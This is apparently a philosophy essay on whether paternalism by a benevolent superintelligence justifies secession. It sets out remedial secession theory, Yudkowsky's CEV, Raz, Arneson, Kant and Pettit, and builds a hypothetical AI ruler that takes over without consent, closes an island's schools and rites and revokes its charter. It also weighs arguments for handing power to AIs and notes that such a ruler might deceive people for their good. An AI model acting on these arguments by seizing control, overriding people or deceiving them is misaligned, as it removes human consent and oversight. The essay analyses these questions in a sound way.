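# Whether paternalism by a benevolent superintelligence is a grievance that justifies secession

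## Secession as a remedy for injustice, and the benevolent ruler imagined

Secession is a group's withdrawal from a state along with the land it lives on. Unlike emigration, it takes territory from the state. Philosophers paid the subject little attention until the 1990s, when the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia led them to ask when a group may secede against the state's will. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan gave one of the leading answers, that a group may do so only as a last resort against grave injustice.

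Buchanan and his critics have in mind governments run by people. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human institution, would be a different kind of ruler. Suppose one governed a people, tried to serve them, overrode their wishes only where it judged that they would agree if they were wiser and better informed, and was usually right. Could it still do them an injustice grave enough to justify secession? One could answer no, because people who are safe and well cared for have no serious complaint. One could also answer yes, because denying people a say in how they are ruled is itself the injustice, however well they are ruled. Or the answer could depend on what the ruler overrides, since stopping a man from drinking poison by mistake is very different from closing his temple.

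### Leaving by agreement, leaving without it, and having a right to leave

Secession is consensual when the state agrees to it or its constitution allows it. Norway left Sweden by negotiation in 1905, the Supreme Court of Canada has described a constitutional route by which Quebec might leave Canada, and the Ethiopian constitution grants a right to secede, subject to two super-majorities and a waiting period. Secession is unilateral when a group takes its territory out of a state without that state's consent or constitutional sanction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, unilateral secession is more frequent, more controversial and more likely to bring large-scale violence, which is why it most needs a theory. Buchanan does not object to groups leaving by agreement, even if they have suffered no injustice, as Seymour stresses in *Secession as a Remedial Right*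 (2007). A people whose superintelligent ruler was willing to let them go would not need to prove a grievance.

A "right to secede" can mean either a bare permission or a claim-right. If a group has a bare permission, it does nothing wrong by leaving, but others are free to resist, just as each of two chess players is permitted to win and neither has to let the other do it. If the group has a claim-right, others have a duty not to interfere. So an argument that a group may leave does not yet show that its state must stand aside, and writers on secession often fail to make clear which of the two they are defending. A bare permission may be useful against an ordinary state, since rebels sometimes win, but it would be almost useless against a superintelligence. A people in that position needs the ruler to have a duty not to interfere, and a ruler that tries to do right would at least give that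 duty some weight.

An absolute claim-right to secede would oblige everyone else to respect it even if secession caused a regional war, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry dismisses it as implausible for that reason. The right usually proposed is pro tanto, meaning that it holds unless weightier considerations defeat it. Showing that a group has such a right doesn't settle whether it may secede, but it shifts the burden of argument to those who would stop it, who must now name a weightier consideration. The danger of war is the obvious one, though how far it should raise the bar for secession is disputed.

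### Buchanan's grounds

Remedial theories, of which Buchanan's is the best known, model secession on revolution. On this view no group starts out with a right to break up a state. It acquires one when the state violates other, more basic rights and nothing short of leaving will put the matter right. Buchanan accepts three kinds of injustice as grounds:

1. Large-scale violation of basic human rights, with genocide as the extreme. Seymour's example is the treatment of the Kurds in northern Iraq.
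2. Unjust annexation. The Baltic republics, which left the Soviet Union in 1991, were taking back a sovereignty that the Soviet Union had wrongly taken from them. How far into the past a group may reach for such a claim is a problem that remedial theorists have yet to solve.
3. Persistent breach of an autonomy agreement, that is, of a state's binding promise that a group within it may govern itself in stated matters. Slobodan Milošević's destruction of Kosovo's autonomy in 1989 is the standard case.

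According to Seymour, most of Buchanan's writings list only rights violations and annexation as grounds for secession, and Buchanan added broken autonomy agreements in the early 2000s. In 2021 he was considering a fourth ground, a state's refusal to negotiate over autonomy with a group that has a reasonable claim to it. Under a stricter remedial theory, only persistent, large-scale violations of basic human rights justify secession, and neither annexation nor a broken autonomy agreement is enough by itself.

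Seymour accepts the remedial approach but thinks Buchanan's list omits a different injustice, the denial of internal self-determination. He defines internal self-determination as a nation's power to develop itself economically, socially and culturally and to settle its own political status inside the larger state. He argues partly from law, reading the United Nations' 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations as allowing secession where a state systematically violates human rights, represents a people unfairly or denies it internal self-determination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a much narrower account of the law, which limits the unilateral right to cases of colonial domination, unlawful foreign occupation or a regime like apartheid.

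These differences seldom matter for an ordinary tyrant, whose rule tends to justify secession under every version. They matter a great deal for a benevolent ruler, because a government that commits no massacres can give no grounds for secession under the strict version and still give them under versions with longer lists of grievances.

### Why injustice should cost a state its land

The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer argued in 1991 that people may no longer owe a state obedience and still have no right to take territory from it. Every theory of secession since has had to answer this objection. If the state annexed the territory, the people can claim it because it was theirs before. For other grounds, remedial theorists argue that a state has a right to control land and rule the people on it because it provides justice for them. If it instead inflicts grave and lasting injustice on some of them,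 it loses its claim to the part of the country where they live once secession is the only remedy left.

This reasoning depends on the premise that justice is the basis of territorial claims. A theorist who cannot defend that premise seems merely to favour existing borders and to place the burden of proof on secessionists for no reason. Buchanan tries to meet this objection with a theory that bases legitimacy (the moral justification for exercising political power over people) on justice. On this premise, a benevolent superintelligence that protected everyone's rights better than any previous government would seem to have a stronger claim to territory than any state has had, but only if it could provide full justice while giving people no part in their own government. Defenders of the second answer deny that it could.

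To justify secession, an injustice has to be grave enough to undermine the state's title to rule. It also has to persist, so a single bad law that the next parliament repeals does not count. And secession has to be the last resort, which in practice means that the group has sought redress and failed to get it. Bertram's *Secession* (2007) applied these tests to Kosovo and Scotland. Albanian Kosovars had recently suffered sustained injustice and violations of their rights. Scots had suffered injustice in the past, but by 2007 they had their own parliament and supplied a good proportion of British cabinet ministers. On Buchanan's view, Kosovo could secede but Scotland could not, and Bertram doubted that London would act unjustly if it refused Scotland independence even after a majority had voted for it. Contented subjects of a benevolent superintelligence would be rather like Bertram's Scots,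 except that they might have no parliament of their own and no ministers in the government.

Part of the argument for such strictness concerns incentives. A strict rule gives just states immunity from break-up, gives unjust states a reason to reform, and lets governments grant powers to a province without fear of also giving it a right to leave. It is unclear how much of this applies to a benevolent superintelligence, because a ruler stipulated to be benevolent needs no threat of secession to make it behave well.

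From here on, "grievance" means an injustice of a kind and gravity that is a ground for secession under a remedial theory. Discontent alone is not a grievance, however widespread it is.

Other theories do not require a grievance. Choice theories, such as Christopher Wellman's, hold that a majority in a territory may vote to leave even a perfectly just state, provided that both the new state and the remaining one can function. Nationalist theories hold that a nation has a right, or at least a strong claim, to its own state simply because it is a nation.

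### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known attempt to explain what it would mean for a ruler to act on what people would want if they were wiser. It starts with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Someone who knew where the diamond was and gave Fred box A would not be helping him.

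In Yudkowsky's example, a helper could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him make his mistake and learn from it. Advising Fred or opening the boxes leaves the choice to him, while destroying A removes it. Secretly moving the diamond gives him what he wants but leaves him believing that he guessed right. Knowing what Fred would want isn't enough to determine which of these actions are acceptable, and much of the disagreement over benevolent rule is about that question.

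Fred's idealized values are what he would want if he knew more, reasoned better and were more like the person he wishes to be. In the example of the boxes, Fred needs to learn only one fact to want what his idealized self would want. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks what computer code he would want a superintelligence to run. To reach his idealized values, this Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky wonders whether the hunter-gatherer would even recognise the men he might become.

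Three terms measure what can go wrong in such an extrapolation.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious. At long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

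Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred's volition about bananas is muddled if he would not want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't.

Spread is unpredictability in the extrapolation, which yields several probable outcomes. For example, there may be a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want the banana, and nothing available can make the prediction more certain.

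Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to everybody at once. A superintelligence built on it would act on the wishes humanity would agree on if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. Being closer to the people we wish to be can mean having different motives as well as more accurate beliefs. Suppose that Fred has decided to murder Steve and says he is protecting others, but he actually hates Steve and also believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky excludes the murder from Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan in horror. Yudkowsky considers this a medium-distance judgment.

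The system would weigh how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a faint, muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to heed objections more readily than it acted on wishes. If our remote future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that is a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. When people's extrapolated wishes are hard to predict, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. Before finishing the paper, he made several of these rules provisional, so that humanity's extrapolated wishes might rewrite them.

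He was wary of people applying the idea to one another. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, he wrote, that settles the matter between them, because people extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of meddling for other people's good. He did not apply this rule to a superintelligence, which he thought called for different precautions: "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies." He presented CEV as a starting procedure for finding out what arrangement people would want, not as a design for permanent government. He guessed that they would choose a few comprehensible background rules over a power that managed the details of their lives. A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds that nobody should attempt it with a first advanced AI, and that the system should leave people alone where their idealized wishes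 fail to agree, as they may about pizza toppings.

More recent writers on AI treat CEV as a precursor. *Positive Alignment* (2026) keeps the concern with human flourishing but drops the assumption that it can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. If that assumption is wrong, there may often be no fact about what a whole people would want on reflection, even when a ruler claims to know it. The benevolent superintelligence considered here is, by assumption, usually right about what idealized values recommend, when those values recommend anything.

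### Paternalism

A ruler that acts on people's idealized values against their present ones is a paternalist. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions for paternalism. One party must interfere with another's liberty or autonomy, do so without that person's consent, and do so only because it believes the interference will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. Lying counts as interference, and so does withholding information to which the person has a right. The consent condition covers people who don't know that anyone is interfering with them, so the secret switch of Fred's diamond would at least meet that condition. The motive condition excludes many kinds of interference, such as a ruler closing a school because its pupils were learning to make bombs to use on their neighbours.

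A benevolent ruler that accurately extrapolates what people would want might still manipulate them. *Position* (2026), which argues for fixed minimum standards of honesty and lawfulness in AI systems, observes that a system following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorses some benevolent deception.

Correcting a factual error is very different from overruling a considered choice, and philosophers distinguish the two in more than one way. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. The related distinction between weak and strong paternalism depends on whether a person is mistaken about means or ends. A weak paternalist may restrain someone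 who jumps from a window expecting to float to the ground, because he is mistaken about a fact. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, he has at worst made a mistake about values, and only a strong paternalist would claim the authority to correct it.

Idealized values complicate this, because a person's values can be mistaken by a standard that is still in some way their own. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe compares two patients. A doctor gives the first, a Jehovah's Witness, a blood transfusion the patient has refused, because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken. That standard is external to the patient. The second, Mr. R., is newly paralysed after a riding accident and asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator, although two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition.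 An intern wants to refuse his request and appeals to the values Mr. R. has long lived by. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism and thinks it is easier to justify than the external kind. He also asks whether the person could come to accept the corrected judgment by deliberating, or only through a conversion that bypasses reason.

The second of these questions is close to what Yudkowsky calls distance. A superintelligence that follows idealized values is an internal paternalist in the standard it applies. But the people it overrules may never be able to recognise that standard as theirs, and at long distance they plainly cannot as they are now. Ben-Moshe's ideal self is only the present self with a fuller imagination or more coherent judgments, so his case for internal paternalism may not extend to selves that the living person would find incomprehensible. Whether any such self can consent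 on a person's behalf is a separate and harder question.

### An island under a benevolent superintelligence

No superintelligence governs anyone, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports that no established literature directly addresses even a limited governing role for one. This section therefore uses an invented example.

Imagine an island people of two million, with a language and a religion of their own, inside a larger state that once granted them a charter of self-rule over schooling, worship and local law. A benevolent superintelligence now governs the whole state. At first it confirmed the charter. The islanders are secure in life and welfare: nobody goes hungry, the hospitals are superb, and the ruler neither kills nor tortures anyone, nor jails people for dissent. It looks to the islanders' own idealized values. (Under CEV proper it would look to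 those of all humanity, of which two million people make up roughly one part in four thousand.) For what it takes to be the islanders' good, and over the objections of most of them, it has done four things:

- (a) It forbids a dangerous practice that adults knowingly choose: deep diving on a single breath, say, which kills a few of them every year.
- (b) It has closed the schools and rites that carry the islanders' language and religion.
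- (c) It has revoked the charter of self-rule.
- (d) It took over their government, at the outset, without asking them.

Of the four, (c) is closest to a ground on Buchanan's list. He speaks of persistent breach, and (c) is a single act of revocation. But Milošević's revocation of Kosovo's autonomy was also a single act, and the effects of (c) last as long as the charter stays revoked. On the strict version of the theory, even (c) would not count as a ground for secession.

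The takeover in (d) resembles annexation, but the superintelligence is not a foreign state, it moved no border, and the island was not sovereign beforehand. The takeover is also an unusual case of paternalism, because it replaces the islanders' judgment with the ruler's on every public question at once rather than overriding a particular choice.

Closing the schools and rites, as in (b), would have to qualify as a large-scale violation of basic human rights to justify secession as a remedy. That depends on whether those rights protect a people's freedom to practice its religion and pass on its language even when the ruler leaves their bodies and livelihoods untouched. Closing a school for the pupils' sake also interferes with teachers and parents, whom the closure is not meant to benefit. Dworkin would call this impure paternalism.

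The ban on diving in (a) is clearly hard paternalism, because the divers know the risk and accept it. It has the weakest claim to a place on the list. Even if basic human rights include a right to risk one's own life, a ban on one sport is far from the injustices Buchanan had in mind.

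## The case that well-meant, rights-respecting rule gives no ground for secession

A defender of the superintelligence can admit that the islanders have a lot to complain about and still deny that they have a grievance, on the grounds that a ruler that protects everyone's basic rights and serves everyone's good has committed no grave injustice.

### Discontent under a just state

Remedial theorists base a state's claim to rule on the justice it provides, so they do not treat the number of residents who want to leave as grounds for secession. Even if nine in ten islanders wanted independence, a remedial theorist would still have to ask whether the ruler had wronged them.

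Permanent minorities are a hard case for this approach. Suppose a religious group thinks that the state should follow its faith, respects human rights, and lives in a country that firmly separates church and state. Most people who lose a vote in a democracy can hope to win the next one, but this group will keep losing on the question it cares about most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on secession treats its claim to secede as plausible enough to consider, though nobody has worked out a full theory of it. The political philosopher Anna Stilz thinks that a state should respond to such a minority's lasting alienation if the minority's aims are consistent with basic justice and institutional change could meet them. The change she has in mind is usually more self-government within the state. She thinks secession also requires that the minority has suffered an injustice, because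 otherwise its claim would not outweigh the value of political stability and the risk of violence.

By that reasoning, the ruler may owe the islanders some self-government, but they still may not take the island. A defender of the superintelligence can answer almost any particular complaint in the same way, by conceding that the ruler acted wrongly and ought to put it right, but denying that this gives anyone a right to secede. Similarly, when critics such as Margaret Moore object that nationalism, rather than injustice, drives most independence movements, remedial theorists answer that their theory covers only unilateral secession and leaves room for a generous view of autonomy within a state.

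Buchanan's argument from incentives supports the same conclusion. He argues that a state should be able to secure its borders by governing justly, and that a just state has a claim to international support in keeping its territory intact. Under a choice theory, governing justly would not secure a state's borders, because a majority in a region could leave however well the state treated the region. A choice theory might even reward bad conduct. Wellman's version lets a region secede only if it could run a functioning state, so a government that feared losing a region would have a reason to keep it incapable of governing itself.

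The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the related argument that a constitutional right to secede lets a minority that loses a vote leave, or threaten to leave and so gain a veto over everyone else. Buchanan replied that requiring super-majorities and waiting periods could make the threat weak enough to tolerate. An island that could credibly threaten to secede from the superintelligence might likewise extract favours at its neighbours' expense, if such a ruler would respond to threats and rewards at all.

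This case relies on the idea that a state earns its territory by what it does for people, but Wellman starts from much the same idea and reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks a state's authority over land and people is legitimate only so far as the state performs the functions of government adequately. If a region could perform them for itself, he argues, the state does not need that region, which puts its claim to the region in doubt. On his conditions, the islanders could leave a ruler that had done everything well. To block this conclusion, the defender has to claim that authority belongs to whoever would govern best, even if others would govern well enough.

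### Raz on authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority seems to support this stronger claim. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls it the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority. For Raz, to have authority is to be able to give people duties by commanding them. Such a duty gives a person a new reason to act and a reason to set aside some of her own reasons. If a legitimate authority orders a farmer to stop drawing water from a river, she should stop without weighing the order against what her crops would gain.

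Raz's best-known condition for legitimacy, the normal justification thesis, says that a directive binds someone only if letting it guide her would help her act better on the reasons she already has. The dependence condition also requires the authority to try to weigh those same reasons when it issues directives, which is why Raz describes authority as a service. The independence condition limits authority to matters where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself.

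Consent matters little in this theory. Raz thinks that neither consent to a ruler nor respect for a ruler can justify authority that fails these conditions, except in marginal cases, where either can be decisive. So the superintelligence does not lack authority merely because it took over without asking the islanders.

A ruler that is usually right about what people would want on reflection seems to satisfy the normal justification thesis easily, on anything from drug doses to flood defences. The remaining gap is that people could in principle want something worthless even on reflection. Raz thinks that reasons are facts about what is valuable, and that people can be wrong about them, so a ruler that followed such a want would not be helping anyone do what they had reason to do.

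The independence condition is a much greater obstacle. Raz values autonomy because people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by committing themselves to projects, causes and relationships. A wise stranger might pick a better husband for a woman than she would pick herself, but part of the value of her marriage is that she chose it. On the island, this condition would leave the ruler with authority over some matters but not others. The ruler can have authority over the safe level of arsenic in drinking water, because setting it is not how people make their lives their own. How to worship and what to teach one's children are much closer to the choices Raz had in mind. Even the diving ban is doubtful, because some divers may have built their lives around the sport.

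A defender can accept this and still resist secession. When a directive fails Raz's test, people have no duty to obey it, so a diver who slips into the water at night does the ruler no wrong. But Brilmayer's objection still applies, because people may owe a state no obedience and yet have no right to take its land. The defender can add that autonomy in Raz's sense requires informed choices among diverse and valuable options. By curing disease and ending poverty, the superintelligence may have given the islanders many more of these options than it took away. This is a fair reply about diving but a poor one about the schools and rites, which were among the most valuable options the islanders had. Raz also requires that choices be free from coercion.

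In his revised account, *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz wrote that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects. If they cannot reliably tell whether it meets the conditions, they will follow it only haphazardly. Readers of the island example are told that the superintelligence is usually right, but the islanders have no such guarantee. They can see that the hospitals are good, but they cannot check a claim that after fifty years of reflection they would be glad to have lost their religion.

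Kirby thinks Raz has to choose between two versions of his theory of authority. If subjects must reliably believe that an authority is legitimate, they can obey it and still rely on their own judgment, much as people do when they take good advice. If they need no such belief, a government can have authority to promote a true view of the good life among citizens who reject it. Raz wanted both results. A defender of the superintelligence needs the second version, because most islanders think the ruler is wrong about what is good for them, but then loses Raz's assurance that people under legitimate authority are still using their own judgment about whom to follow.

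### Arneson on the right to a share of power

Raz designed his test for authority in general, and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. The philosopher Richard Arneson denies that democracy has any special source of legitimacy. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), he agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic. But he thinks democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative.

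An obvious objection is that people are equals, so each should have an equal share of power. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say* gives a simplified account of Arneson's 2004 reply, which is that people are not equal in the respects that matter here. They differ greatly in how much they care about political work, how well they can work out what justice requires, and how skilled they are at politics. On this view, the only reason to give everyone a say is its good effects, such as preventing corrupt elites from abusing their power.

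On this view, a superintelligence could make democracy unnecessary without any change of principle. Democracy has only had to outperform kings, juntas and ruling parties, and the case for it would no longer hold if something better became feasible. Nor would people need the vote to protect them from abuse if the ruler really were benevolent and stayed so. The island example assumes such a ruler, but actual people could not safely assume that theirs was one.

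But Arneson's comparison includes every feasible alternative, and in one of them the islanders govern themselves with the superintelligence as their adviser. If they did as well that way as under direct rule, his argument would give the superintelligence no reason to take over. The argument also concerns only who should hold power, not what the holder may do with it, so it helps to justify the takeover far more than the closing of the schools. Other philosophers reject his starting point, arguing that superior knowledge gives nobody a right to rule and that people who depend on a master's goodwill are not free.

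### Yudkowsky's case for extrapolated wishes

Raz and Arneson give reasons for letting a better judge rule. Yudkowsky explains, as they do not, why that judge should follow people's extrapolated wishes over the ones they now express. He thought direct voting was a bad idea because people's decisions often conflict with their volitions. An electorate that votes against repairing a dam because it wrongly believes the dam is sound is making Fred's mistake about the boxes. Under CEV the vote would still count for something, but the voters' predictable horror when the dam burst could outweigh it.

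The voters in that example are wrong about a fact, but Yudkowsky also wanted to leave room for people to discover that they are wrong about morality. He asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, because the programmers of such a system might look at the future it predicted before starting it, and stop it if they were appalled. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to the America of 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but other people would be horrified that federal law had imposed abolition on every state instead of letting the whites in each state vote on it. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. With a veto, these people could have blocked changes that few Americans would now want to undo. Yudkowsky expected something in humanity's distant future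 to horrify people alive today, however good that future was.

If he is right, the islanders' outrage does not prove that the ruler has wronged them. The history of the American South partly supports him. As the Stanford entry argues, a minority whose basic values include slavery does not gain a claim to a separate state just because those values would not prevail without one. But slaveholders were wronging other people, whereas the islanders' worship and diving do no comparable harm to outsiders. The islanders also have to live by a prediction of what they would come to think, while nobody in 1800 had to live by the standards of 2000.

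Yudkowsky's third argument is that extrapolation should start with a collective process, which could later decide to give every individual complete freedom. He considered extrapolating each person's wishes separately, so that no majority could overrule anyone, but rejected this because such a process could never revise the rules governing how those wishes interact, so any mistake in them would be permanent. It would also have to decide who counts as an individual. A six-month-old's mind does not contain a plan to become an adult, so a system that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might turn the child into something no parent would recognise as human.

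He made this argument from caution. When a libertarian correspondent objected to the coercion that CEV might allow, Yudkowsky replied that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to allow it. He would have advocated starting with individuals if an individual process could turn into a collective one but not the reverse. The argument therefore does not apply well to secession. An independent island could later ask the superintelligence to take it back, so letting it go would not be a permanent mistake of the kind he feared, though losing a language might well be.

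Yudkowsky also conceded that his procedure does not guarantee rights. If 80 per cent of humanity were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. The only safeguard he could suggest was a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off, but not steer it. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would then produce their own bill of rights. The argument of this section assumes a ruler that is certain to respect rights, so that ruler needs some commitment besides CEV.

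He guessed that people would choose a few background rules, more like laws of nature than legal regulations. One such rule today, which he would have liked to change, is that people age, weaken and die. He cited Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* as a picture of a future in which humanity has lost. The robots in the story protect people from death and distress but care nothing for their liberty.

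He also thought that the more narrowly a system steers people toward one particular future, the more agreement it should need among their extrapolated wishes. By this standard the superintelligence would need very strong agreement to close the islanders' schools and end their rites, since that destroys something they already have and pushes them toward one way of life. These guidelines were among the rules he had made provisional, so they are evidence of what he thought a good system would do, but CEV might not keep them.

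Yudkowsky saw CEV as a way to give humanity time to mature. As people became wiser and better informed, their decisions would come to match their volitions, and they would then decide by direct vote what the system did. This makes the paternalism easier to defend, because it is meant to end. But the system that had found the islanders unready to vote would also judge when they were ready.

### Recent arguments for handing power to AI

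Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues for a more lasting transfer of power in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). He thinks humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because AIs could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. He wants AIs that revise their values in response to moral argument, and he fears AIs that would lock in today's moral beliefs. He argues that past societies made terrible moral errors, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them.

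His conditions are demanding. Before handing over most decisions, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other ends. The AIs should be good at philosophy, willing to keep changing their minds, stable in their goals and intelligent enough for the decisions they would make. They should also have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company.

He gives two replies to the objection that even a benevolent dictator wrongs people by ruling them. The first is that participation may well have only instrumental value, which is Arneson's view. Societies already deny children the vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. The second is that if digital minds come to outnumber humans enormously, and AIs would protect them better than humans would, the benefit to them could outweigh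 the loss to the humans who no longer rule. This second reply does not help to justify the island's ruler, which acted for the islanders' own good, so there is no huge benefit to anyone else to outweigh their loss.

He also considers letting people decide with AI advice, the alternative that Arneson's comparison has to include. He argues that a beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve them, and that people would ignore the moral advice they most needed. The chess analogy works well where everyone has the same aim, as Carlsen and the beginner do because both want to win. But the islanders and their ruler disagree about what a good life on the island would be.

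Some readers commenting on the essay in Forethought's newsletter worried about who would control the AIs. One argued that states and companies can rewrite an AI's values, so whoever had that access could capture every institution at once. Adelstein answered that AIs controlled by a state or corporation would presumably not be virtuous. The reader replied that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait until they held power, and then seize control of them. This is a serious objection to any actual transfer of power, though the island example rules it out by assumption.

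Another objection is that nobody can test an AI's moral judgment without already knowing the answers. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein accepts that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable and does not guarantee that AIs will find them. Raz's knowability requirement raises the same difficulty for the islanders, who would have to judge their ruler's wisdom without being able to check it.

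A more sympathetic reader distinguished political power from agency over one's own life. Most people have almost no political power now, the reader pointed out, and might live more freely under a benevolent emperor than they do today. This is a good defence of a ruler that takes over the government and then leaves people alone, but it doesn't justify one that closes their schools.

Bentham's Bulldog would also leave humans a domain of their own. He suggests that they might keep full control of the solar system while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. If the transfer of power happens early, he wants a legal process for humans to take it back. He expects AIs to gain power through political rights, through bargains, or gradually as people come to rely on them. The islanders' ruler took power without asking and then revoked the one domain they had, so Bentham's Bulldog's essay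 supports rule by AI in general much better than it supports this ruler.

### The verdict on the island

A defender of the superintelligence can easily reply that a mistaken safety rule like the diving ban is nowhere near a grave injustice, even if the ban is a bad law and, under Raz's independence condition, the divers have no duty to obey it.

The takeover gives the islanders no ground for secession either, if Arneson is right that nobody has a basic right to a share of power. They lost their votes but are better governed. Under Raz's theory, their consent is neither necessary to justify a good ruler nor enough to justify a bad one.

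Revoking the charter is harder to excuse, because Buchanan lists persistent breach of an autonomy agreement among the grounds for secession. A defender of the no-secession view has to adopt the stricter remedial theory, which recognises only large-scale violations of basic human rights. The defender could argue that self-government, like democracy, is valuable for its results, so islanders whom the superintelligence governs better than they governed themselves have not suffered a grave injustice. If the superintelligence was still wrong to break its word, on this view it should restore the charter and the island should stay.

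The defender also holds that closing the schools and rites gives the islanders no right to secede, provided that basic human rights do not include practising a religion and passing on a language. In that case, the islanders have suffered a loss that their idealized selves would accept. If basic human rights do include these things, the ruler has violated them on a large scale and is no longer the rights-respecting ruler that this argument defends.

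## The case that rule without a say is itself the grievance

A critic of the superintelligence can admit that no government has ever served the islanders better and still think it wrongs them, because it answers to nobody and gives them no part in ruling themselves. If the critic is right, the takeover in (d) was unjust, and would have been unjust even if the superintelligence had then left the divers, the schools and the charter alone.

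### Paternal government and the kind master

Immanuel Kant took this view in his 1793 essay "Theory and Practice." He described a government that looks after its people as a father looks after young children. It treats them as unable to tell what is good for them, so they depend on the ruler's judgment about how they should be happy, and on the ruler's kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called this the greatest despotism imaginable. He thought that people are entitled to seek happiness in their own way as long as they leave others free to do the same. A paternal ruler takes that freedom from them even when the ruler's choices make them happy.

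The father in Kant's analogy acts on his own idea of what is good for the children, whereas the superintelligence acts on the islanders' idealized values. That makes its rule less presumptuous, but the islanders still have to wait for someone else to tell them what they want.

Kant is little help to a secessionist, though. In the same essay he denied that subjects may ever resist the head of state by force, even a tyrant. *Kant, Political Justification and Unilateral Secession* develops a theory of secession from his view that people have conclusive rights to land only inside a political society. On this theory, no group has a title to its territory that it could keep when it leaves. The theory permits unilateral secession only where political society has dissolved into a state of nature, and an orderly island with superb hospitals is far from that condition.

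The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better doesn't give someone a right to command, and he calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking and still have no right to take away his cigarettes. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others. But he thinks nobody may rule other people on grounds those people could reasonably reject, and people can reasonably disagree about who is wise enough to rule.

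Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* finds the same distinction in an American court case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely offenders are to reoffend, when sentencing, but could not let it determine the sentence. Rost points out that predicting better than judges would not give a program the right to decide who loses their liberty. Rost adds that the line between advising and deciding holds when the gap in ability is modest, because judges can still form their own view. This is a problem for any plan to let the islanders govern themselves with the superintelligence as their adviser, because their votes might become a formality if they could never tell when to ignore its advice.

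Estlund's argument shows at most that wisdom gives the superintelligence no right to rule. It does not show how wrong it would be for the superintelligence to rule anyway. Philip Pettit argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that such rule leaves people unfree, which is a more serious charge.

Pettit considers three things that might justify a state's monopoly of power: the benefits it provides, the merits of those who run it, and the fact that it doesn't impose a will of its own on its citizens. A benevolent superintelligence would provide enormous benefits and have great merit, which for Pettit means expertise and equal concern for every citizen. He thinks neither is enough. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only while the master is content to let him. The seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest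 man in the world", just as much as someone who serves the worst. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere at will in a person's basic liberties, whether or not they use it. On this view, life under a benevolent dictator is a kind of slavery, however good the laws.

While the superintelligence honoured the island's charter, the islanders ran their own schools and nobody interfered. On Pettit's account they were already unfree, because the superintelligence could end their self-rule whenever it chose.

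A defender could argue that the superintelligence's benevolence stops it from interfering at will, but kindness restrains a kind master in the same way, and he still has power over his slaves. Pettit wants citizens to share equally in controlling the state, through elections, legal challenges and authorities that check one another. The islanders have no share in controlling the superintelligence.

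He also holds that citizens of a legitimate state should contest its laws within the system, at the ballot box, in the courts or by civil disobedience, while citizens of an illegitimate one may try to replace the regime if the collateral harm is acceptable. This is a bare permission, not a claim-right. It would allow the islanders to seek a new government for the whole state, but not, by itself, to take the island out of it.

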